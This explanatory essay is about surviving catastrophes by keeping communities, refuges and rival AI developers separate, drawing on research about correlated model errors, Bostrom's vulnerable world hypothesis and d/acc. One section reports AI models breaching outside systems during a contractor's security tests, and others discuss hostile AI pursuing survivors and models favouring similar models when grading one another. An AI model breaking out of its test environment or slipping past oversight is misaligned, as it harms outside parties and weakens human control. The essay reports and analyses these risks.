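Newberry calls the strategy "mitigation through modularity". It aims to keep one disaster from reaching every part, and to ensure survivors can resettle lost parts faster than disasters destroy them, rather than to make disasters less likely. Newberry reports that the futurist Anders Sandberg uses a birth-death model to study this at galactic scale. New civilisations and resettled areas count as births, and collapses as deaths. Under fairly reasonable assumptions about the rates, the whole can last for an astronomically long time even though any part can still collapse. But the model assumes that the parts face fully independent risks, which excludes the kind of event in the last column of the table.

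The strategy's value therefore depends on which disasters are independent. Newberry thinks it would be at least somewhat effective against asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, climate change, and both natural and engineered pandemics. He doubts it would help much against unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), stellar explosions, or a collapse of the vacuum of space. Engineered pandemics are the most doubtful entry on the first list, because an attacker can release an engineered virus in many places at once, whereas a natural one stops at a closed border unless somebody happens to carry it across.

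Unlike a volcanic eruption, an AI trying to remove humans as an obstacle could also search for survivors. Newberry considers two ways to escape it, sending a group away from Earth too fast to be caught or hiding one in space, and finds neither promising. Turchin and Green are slightly more hopeful about small, remote groups, because hunting them down might take more of a hostile AI's resources than ignoring them. They add that the AI's calculation could change over time. This protection is weak because it would last only while the group stayed harmless, and a group that resettled the Earth would no longer be harmless.

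Newberry complains that people usually start with a project they already like, such as a town on Mars, and then list the risks it might reduce. He recommends starting with a risk and asking what would separate communities from it. One way to do this is to imagine the cheapest "safe city" for each risk, designed so that the city and the rest of the world would each probably survive a catastrophe in the other.

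To guard against pandemics, such a city would restrict travel and imports, avoid tourism, and earn its income from something like software. Border controls would matter much less in a nuclear war, where the main threat to human survival would be smoke that blocks the sun and ruins harvests. The city would need food that doesn't depend on sunlight, and diplomatic relations good enough that nobody aimed a missile at it. The same food supply would help after an asteroid impact or a huge eruption. Few of Newberry's imagined cities are in space, and few resemble a sealed biodome, since most biodomes need sunlight too.

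A divided civilisation can survive a series of disasters even if no single community could survive them all. One community can survive a pandemic and another the dark years after a volcanic eruption, provided that the survivors have time to resettle between disasters. It may also be better to build many cheap havens than one expensive one. A single haven that works with probability 0.9 has a 0.1 chance of failing. If ten cruder havens each work with probability 0.3, the chance that they all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. That advantage disappears if all ten follow the same flawed plan.

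A reader of the essay made a good objection to starting from known risks: some of the worst dangers may be ones nobody has thought of. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord rates unforeseen dangers of human origin roughly level with engineered pandemics over the next century, and only unaligned AI higher. A remote community that can feed itself might survive a disaster that nobody foresaw. This is a reason to keep some general-purpose separation even if a specific measure against each known risk would be cheaper.

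A single world government could carry out all of these measures. It could order some cities to close their borders and others to store food, and it might do so better than rival powers that refused to pay for one another's safety. But if that government became a tyranny, it could take control of every haven. Newberry includes robust totalitarianism among the dangers that separation could reduce, but this works only if some communities are beyond the tyrant's reach. A multipolar world has an advantage here because a singleton can't create that independence through better planning.

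### What island refuges have shown

The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a real test of separation. *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005) reports that the pandemic killed about 19 to 22 per cent of the population of Western Samoa, 10 per cent in Tahiti and 5 per cent in Fiji. Turchin and Green report that effective quarantine prevented every death in neighbouring American Samoa and in New Caledonia. The two Samoas are close enough to make a fair comparison. The same ocean surrounded both, but only American Samoa controlled the ships.

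Jehn and colleagues report that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during COVID-19, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Islands generally scored lower on health security, so good hospitals probably don't explain the gap. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000. These are correlations, and a place that can choose elimination usually has other advantages. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not on the mainland, which suggests that the benefit depended on both policy and geography. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* warns that even a well-organised island government may close its border too late, or the closure may fail.

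In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 sovereign island states that had more than 250,000 people and no land borders. Their follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 measures into a score from 0 to 1. The measures included education, military capability, climate vulnerability and health security, according to Newswise. Australia scored highest, at 0.71, while New Zealand scored 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

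Turchin and Green considered much smaller refuges. Their ideal island is several thousand kilometres from any large settlement and has no airport. It supports 100 to 1,000 people with its own food and energy, and it has a harbour and, for protection from tsunamis, a mountain at least a kilometre high. They think only a few of Earth's perhaps one million islands qualify, and they compare 15. One of the most suitable is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 people at a research station and some 3,000 sheep. But Kerguelen has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build a ship and leave unless someone had stored materials there in advance. In Levins's equation, the rate of loss would be low but the rate of resettlement could be zero, so Kerguelen might preserve a few hundred people who never resettle the rest of the world.

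New Zealand is a more plausible starting point for resettlement. Turchin and Green suggest that it could maintain roughly mid-twentieth-century technology on its own and repopulate the Earth within several centuries. Later evidence makes this look optimistic. Jehn reports that a 2025 study by Wilson, Wood and Boyd found that New Zealand produces the ingredients for none of its ten most-used medicines. An island that survived a pandemic could still lose its medicines, fuel and fertiliser if the pandemic ended trade.

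### No refuge from everything

The 2026 review by Jehn and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to compare places across several dangers. They began with 3,200 search results, kept 75 documents, and added 77 that specialists recommended, for a total of 152. They sorted the dangers into three groups:

- sudden loss of sunlight, from a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an impact
- large-scale loss of infrastructure, for example when a solar storm or a cyberattack disables electricity grids
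- biological catastrophes, mainly pandemics.

They found no place resilient to every danger. Australia did well against the widest range because it grows plenty of food, has varied climates, lies in the Southern Hemisphere and can close its borders. But it depends on imports, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. Good government, low inequality and decentralisation helped with every group of dangers, but many other features that helped against one danger were weaknesses against another.

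| Feature | How it helps | How it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Remoteness | A society can shut a pandemic out | Help is far away after infrastructure fails |
| A large industrial base | Factories can switch to making food without sunlight | Production relies on digital systems and long supply chains |
| High-yield farming | There is more food in reserve when harvests shrink | Yields collapse without fertiliser and pesticides |
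| Central coordination | A government can respond quickly to a crisis | The whole system can fail at a single point |

The ranking of countries is weaker evidence than the list of trade-offs. A factor counted if a single document mentioned it once, and the comparison partly reflects how often researchers had written about each country. According to the review, many papers on Australia and New Zealand come from a small group focused on those countries. David Denkenberger, who did not take part in the review but has worked with Jehn, told Live Science that a useful next step would be to estimate how likely and how severe the different catastrophes are. Without such estimates, nobody can say whether the benefits of remoteness outweigh its drawbacks.

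Still, the trade-offs favour variety. If no design survives everything, a world where every country adopted Australia's would be vulnerable to the same disasters as Australia. A world with remote islands, industrial states and regions of small farms would be more likely to have survivors after any one disaster, even if each were more fragile than Australia.

But cutting the parts off from one another would be a mistake. Jehn cites a simulation by Rivers and colleagues (2024) in which most countries could not feed their people through a severe nuclear winter on their own, even after switching to crops and foods that tolerate the dark and cold. With trade, there could be enough for everyone. On a smaller scale, according to the review, imports from Russia averted famine in Europe after Tambora erupted in 1815. Trade moves food to the hungry but also spreads infections and makes countries dependent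 on each other's factories, so the most useful separation is one that a society can switch on and off. Jehn and colleagues conclude that "the ability to disconnect can be protective", which departs from the usual advice that resilient systems should stay open and connected.

### Space settlement as insurance

A town on Mars would escape a pandemic or a nuclear winter on Earth as long as it could survive without supplies from Earth. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) treat independence from the Earth's surface as a key feature of a good refuge, and consider shelters underground as well as in space. A colony that needed regular deliveries would fail soon after Earth did, in a delayed common-cause failure.

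The length of the delay would depend on which essential item ran out first. If a colony has 20 tonnes of some chemical above the minimum it needs, and uses 2 tonnes a year more than it makes, it can last ten years without deliveries, however much food it has. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) sets out this kind of accounting in detail. In its example, a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year needs about 1,800 tonnes of new and replacement equipment annually. Making that equipment on site would raise average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, and the machines that make it would also wear out.

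A space settlement's population also has to be able to replace itself. Nobody yet knows whether pregnancy and childhood would go normally in weak gravity and higher radiation, or whether children raised there could later have children of their own. Turyshev considers Earth-supported habitats and pilot plants for using local resources credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years, but says no one can yet put a date on a self-sustaining population. A space settlement would therefore come too late to protect against anything that might happen in the next few decades.

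Ord also doubts that space settlement is good value. As Newberry summarises his view, it would reduce some risks but might do little about unaligned AI and engineered pandemics, which are among the most serious of this century. Even where it helped, something like a self-sustaining settlement in Antarctica might achieve a similar reduction much more cheaply. Turchin and Green argue that anyone who can't build a self-sustaining base on Devon Island, in the Canadian Arctic, has no chance of building one on Mars. The island, where researchers already practise for Mars, has air, normal gravity and a village 165 kilometres away.

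These objections are about timing and price, which could both improve, but the political scientist Daniel Deudney objects to the colonies themselves. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that spreading into space would create new dangers, including wars between worlds and the use of asteroids as weapons. The skills needed to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also be used to push one towards it. The owners of many European colonies fought even though the colonies were far apart and had little to fight over, which counts against the reply that distance would keep space settlements at peace.

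If Deudney is right, adding settlements raises the chance of an event that destroys them all. Suppose this chance starts at 1 per cent per century and each settlement adds a tenth of a percentage point. With the rates of loss and resettlement used earlier, a civilisation with ten settlements would last about 47 centuries on average, and one with twenty would last about 33.

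## Are rival AI systems different enough to fail separately?

The separate parts of a divided world might be rival AI developers. Several American and Chinese companies have models of similar ability, so if one company's AI failed, its rivals' systems could take over its work or help contain the damage. But this works only if those systems don't have the same flaw. When many firms rely on one algorithm, or on several that behave alike, this is called an algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest across a region that grows only one crop.

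### Why rivals choose the same algorithm

A monoculture can do harm even if no such disease arrives, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

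Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak. A firm's own review ranks the strong candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The algorithm's figures are 70, 15 and 15 per cent.

If both firms do their own reviews, whichever hires first gets the strong candidate 60 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent it hires a weak one, and the other firm's own review then ranks the strong candidate above the remaining weak one 70 per cent of the time (the 60 per cent when she comes first, plus half of the 20 per cent when she comes second). The chance that either firm hires her is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. If both firms use the algorithm, they share one ranking and both miss her whenever it puts her last, so the chance falls to 0.85.

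The table gives each firm's own chance of hiring her, with Firm X's first in each cell.

| | Firm Y does its own review | Firm Y uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm X does its own review** | 44%, 44% | 40.5%, 50.5% |
| **Firm X uses the algorithm** | 50.5%, 40.5% | 42.5%, 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 42.5 per cent instead of the 44 per cent it would get if neither did. The firms can't escape by trusting each other, as the hunters who settle for hare could, because even if both gave up the algorithm, each would gain by going back to it. The strong candidate is most likely to be hired, at 91 per cent, when only one firm uses the algorithm, but that is the worst outcome for the other firm.

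The loss in this example is small, as are most of the losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate. In one case with three candidates, it is about 4 per cent. The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. Both firms would be better off using it if it put the strong candidate last only 10 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies.

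For a civilisation's survival, the cases where everyone fails together matter more than the average loss. AI developers probably face the same incentive, since each has good reason to use the best known training method even if everyone would be safer with a few companies using a different one.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to another 14,042. The researchers looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most right answers anyway. In the larger group, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had chosen at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Models from the same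 company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. When they had models mark one another's answers, the markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This is a problem for any plan in which rival AIs inspect each other, because an inspector may miss a flaw that it shares.

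Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even students who have never met make the same mistakes in exams. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten standard tests, adjusting for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models. On a scale from 0 (no more shared failure than chance) to 1 (the maximum), pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167. Pairs with the least similar patterns averaged 0.086, about half as much but still above chance. Some of this excess may arise only because certain questions are hard for every model.

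Taking a majority vote among AI models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

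For numerical estimates, there is a simple way to count how many independent opinions a group is worth. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two is *r*, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. At 0.78, three forecasters are worth about 1.2. That probably overstates the problem, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasts wrong in the same direction, and human experts would err together too. The result also varies with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, which would make the pair worth about 1.8 independent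 models. A cluster of other models in the same study had an average correlation of 0.90.

Programming offers the best comparison between AI systems and people. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programmers did not talk to one another, yet their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 115. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points. Programs in different languages, written by different companies'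 AIs, sometimes failed on the same cases.

Combining the programs still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. But one very bad program caused more than half of the failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting therefore worked much better against one bad program than against a mistake that most of the programs shared.

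*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share fell below 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model. Using several developers' models adds protection, but much less than you would expect from the number of companies.

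None of these studies measured catastrophic behaviour. Two models could make the same mistakes in law and geometry but differ in whether they obey the people in charge of them. They could also answer exam questions quite differently but share a dangerous flaw if their developers used the same faulty safety method.

### An artificial hivemind?

Models may also resemble each other when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They scored how close the responses were in meaning, with unrelated texts near 0 and identical ones at 1. Responses from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked to advertise a phone case, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o even used some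 of the same phrases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this scale. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Four fifths of the responses from 15 newer models compared time to a river, but many rarer images also appeared, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

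Their strongest complaint is that the hivemind study has no human comparison. Kim and colleagues cite work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that does include one, and it found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. But Schaeffer and colleagues reliably made the responses more varied by changing the prompt, so at least some of the sameness is a default that users can change.

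### Why are the models alike?

The most obvious reason rival systems are similar is that the large developers all train on much of the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* adds that they all use the transformer as their basic design and train on human feedback in similar ways, which may reward the same habits. Researchers and employees also carry successful methods from one company to another.

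Models also learn from each other, because developers sometimes train one model on another's output and AI-written text spreads across the internet into later training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and this kind of contamination as possible causes of the similarity, but companies keep the details of their training secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes. A model trained on a rival's output may come closer to the rival in ability but also pick up its blind spots.

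Even AI models that have nothing in common could fail together if they depend on the same suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. Google designs its own chips but also relies on TSMC. Many developers rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. An interruption at one of these suppliers could stop several rival models from working or improving at the same time, though it would not make them give the same wrong answers.

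### Four developers and one contractor

In 2026, four rival developers shared a weakness in how they tested their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all hired Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that assesses the cybersecurity abilities of AI. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four in late July that their models had breached outside systems during its tests, and that all the breaches came from one issue. Anthropic made its case public on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta followed within a week, and Google was last.

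Meta said that Irregular had set up the test incorrectly and accidentally given the model access to the internet, as Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations, after being told that they were working in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic found no evidence that they had pursued goals of their own. (An earlier breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a separate matter, as Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* explains.)

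This was a common-cause failure, but the shared fault was in the test environment. It's weak evidence that the models reason in similar ways, because the tests required them to attack computer systems. It does show that developers who appear separate can share a hidden dependency. When Martin (2026) reported on the first three cases in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google's case became public weeks later.

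The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' computers and crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Competing airlines cancelled flights on the same day because they used the same security software.

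### The case for sharing

A shared system also has advantages. If a hundred companies use one program, a flaw that one of them finds can be fixed for all, and together they can afford a much more thorough inspection than each could alone. Irregular could warn four developers at once because the fault was in one place. Four contractors might have made four different mistakes, some of which might have gone unnoticed for longer.

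A more varied set of models can also be less accurate. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real CVs. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest model from each of several companies. Those models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

Similar models can leave the same applicants rejected by every firm. In a simulation where each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, even when every firm used a different model. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of those rejected may have been unsuitable, so not all of the difference is necessarily unfair. When the simulation instead let firms compete for staff, applicants who found jobs tended to get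 employers they preferred more if the firms shared a model, because the most popular candidates received several offers and could choose.

A developer that uses a less accurate method for the sake of variety bears the loss itself, while everyone gains from the extra protection. In the hiring table, the firm that keeps its own review while its rival uses the algorithm has the lowest chance of all. Companies are therefore unlikely to provide enough variety unless governments or large customers pay for it, for example by keeping a backup system from a different developer.

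Staggering updates provides some useful separation and is much easier than building different systems. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike said it would send updates to a small group of computers first and to the rest in stages. All its customers could then keep the same software, and a faulty update would reach only some of them before somebody noticed.

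## Do more independent actors mean more ways to cause a catastrophe?

A backup developer or a distant haven is useful only if it survives a disaster elsewhere. If any single actor can destroy everything, each additional actor is a new source of danger rather than a backup. This is the strongest safety argument against a world of many independent powers.

### When one disaster is enough

Suppose that each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of destroying the world in any given year, independently of the others. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the total yearly risk is

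1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each actor's probability *p* of causing a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, a hundred actors create a risk of about 9.5 per cent a year, or about 63 per cent over a decade. For the hundred together to be as safe as one such actor, each would have to be about a hundred times less dangerous.

The same hundred actors are much less alarming if each can ruin only its own hundredth of the world.

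| | One actor | 100 actors, damage stays local | 100 actors, damage spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one disaster in a year | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Chance of losing the whole world in a year | 0.1% | almost zero | 9.5% |
| Average share of the world lost in a year | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Having many independent actors instead of one doesn't change the average loss when damage stays local. It almost removes the chance of losing everything, and survivors can resettle what the others lost. But if damage spreads, having many actors makes both the average loss and the chance of losing everything about 95 times greater.

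Similarity between the actors reduces this kind of risk, though it also makes backups less useful. If the hundred actors were copies of one AI and always behaved identically, the yearly risk would fall back to 0.1 per cent, because either all of them would cause a disaster or none would.

The formula's weakest assumption is that *p* stays the same when *N* changes. A sole ruler has no rivals to fear, but nobody can stop it either, so it might be more or less dangerous than a typical actor among a hundred. Dividing power might also leave every actor too weak to destroy the world. Whether it does depends on how much destruction technology allows a weak actor to cause.

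### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a ball can't be put back once it is drawn.

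Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines a world where a piece of glass, some metal and a battery were enough. Any science student could then destroy a city, and among billions of people some would do it.

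In two milder versions of the scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the damage spreads. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but Bostrom expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years if it is a germ that can kill billions after a single release.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

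- Limited preventive policing: states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- Limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their security is at stake.
- Diverse motives: many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

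Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors each do slight damage | Global warming several times worse than ours | Rules that bind every state |
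| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

A single world government would not automatically remove a Type 1 danger. The potential attackers are individuals, so merging all states into one would leave their number almost unchanged. Policing would help, and separate states could each provide it, but one state that refused would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom therefore thinks some Type 1 dangers would require both preventive policing and global governance. A single government might do no better than many states against a Type 0 danger, because by definition even well-coordinated actors would decide to go ahead.

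He considers weaker remedies and finds them insufficient. Stopping all research would be unrealistic and ruinous, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of would-be attackers might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that a new weapon might let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody, with roughly equal probability. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by about four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of would-be attackers covers only 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about 7.5 per cent of that range.

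Bostrom illustrates sufficient policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrive and alert human officers to anything suspicious. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments might have to build it in advance, because they could have only days or even hours of warning before an attack.

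Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether the benefits of such policing outweigh its dangers. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports central power only for the narrow purpose of preventing mass destruction.

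### Well-meaning actors can be dangerous too

Adding actors can increase the danger even if none of them is malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the harm would exceed the benefit. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, which cools the climate for everyone. If the nineteen were right, the nation that made the largest mistake determined the outcome for all twenty.

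Suppose the project's true value to the world is −1, so it would do harm. Each nation's estimate is the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A nation acts if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and has a probability of 15.9 per cent. The earlier formula then gives the chance that at least one nation acts. The last column gives the chance that more than half of the nations favour the project.

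| Nations able to act | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that a majority is in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 96.8% | less than 0.01% |

If each nation acts on its own judgement, five nations are much more dangerous than one. If they vote and accept the result, they are about five times safer than one. A sole ruler avoids the unilateralist's curse but has only its own judgement, so the safest arrangement in this example is several nations that judge independently but are not allowed to act alone. The advantage shrinks if the nations make the same mistakes.

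Having many actors also makes it less likely that the world misses a good opportunity. If the project's true value were +1, a single nation would wrongly reject it 15.9 per cent of the time, while five nations free to act alone would all reject it only about one time in 10,000. When every actor has a veto, the curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic one can block a useful project.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share information, vote, defer to an existing institution, or demand stronger evidence than they would if nobody else could act. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause worked because the scientists involved respected it, and it lasted until participants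 at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Thomas Austin consulted no comparable group before he released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that it's unclear whether more conformity would have made the past better. Much progress came from people their contemporaries opposed, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. But people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. The record also can't include a mistake that ended civilisation, because no one would have been left to record it. History is therefore a better guide to leaks and unpopular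 ideas than to technologies that could kill everyone.

### What it costs to stop everyone

Surveillance strong enough to stop every dangerous person could also be used to suppress all dissent. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology took control of that government, they might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

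Suppose that universal surveillance removed the 9.5 per cent yearly risk from a hundred actors but created a 1 per cent yearly risk of permanent tyranny. After ten years, the chance of tyranny would be about 10 per cent, far below the 63 per cent chance of destruction without surveillance. After a century, it would be 63 per cent. Surveillance would have given people more time, which is valuable only if they use it to find something safer. Nobody knows how large the risk from each actor really is, and if it were one in a million per year, the hundred together would create a yearly risk of only 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the risk of tyranny from surveillance.

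*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. It points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when the US National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, yet people later judged that the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. The comparison is a fair warning about how governments use threats, but it is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis because neither spies nor terrorists could have killed billions.

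Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, adds that central authorities are often a source of risk. In *d/acc* (2025), he complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid-19 is airborne. He also expects governments to exempt their militaries from AI safety rules, although he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

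### Defence without a central authority

Buterin's alternative is to develop defensive technologies faster than offensive ones, and to choose defences that don't require a central authority. He calls this d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Better defences could reduce the formula's *p* or keep the damage local, so the world would not have to reduce *N*. He also thinks free societies depend on defence being easy, because where attack is easy he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest.

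For biological threats, he names air filtering, wastewater testing, pocket devices that detect viruses in the air, and vaccines that anyone can manufacture from published instructions. For computers, he names secure hardware, sandboxing (which confines a program so that it can't damage the rest of a system) and cryptographic proofs that show whether a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. His defences against manipulation include prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts on X. Solar panels and batteries can keep communities running when a power grid fails.

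These defences don't have to be perfect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that cleaner air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then reduce the infections they pass on by 60 per cent, by wearing masks and staying at home when ill, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96. The outbreak dies out because this is below 1. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends in much this way, with most people voluntarily following simple advice.

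Critics told him that AI might arrive too soon for such defences, so his 2025 essay added two ways to slow it down. The first is legal liability for harm, which could extend beyond an AI's users and developers to the owners of any equipment it hijacks, giving those owners a reason to secure their equipment. The second, if liability is not enough, is a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, and no one could authorise one chip without authorising all of them.

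The second proposal brings back some of the central control that Buterin wants to avoid. Since all three signatures are necessary, any one body could stop the world's AI industry, which is the veto form of the unilateralist's curse. He regards both measures as temporary because he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will be able to do about five years later.

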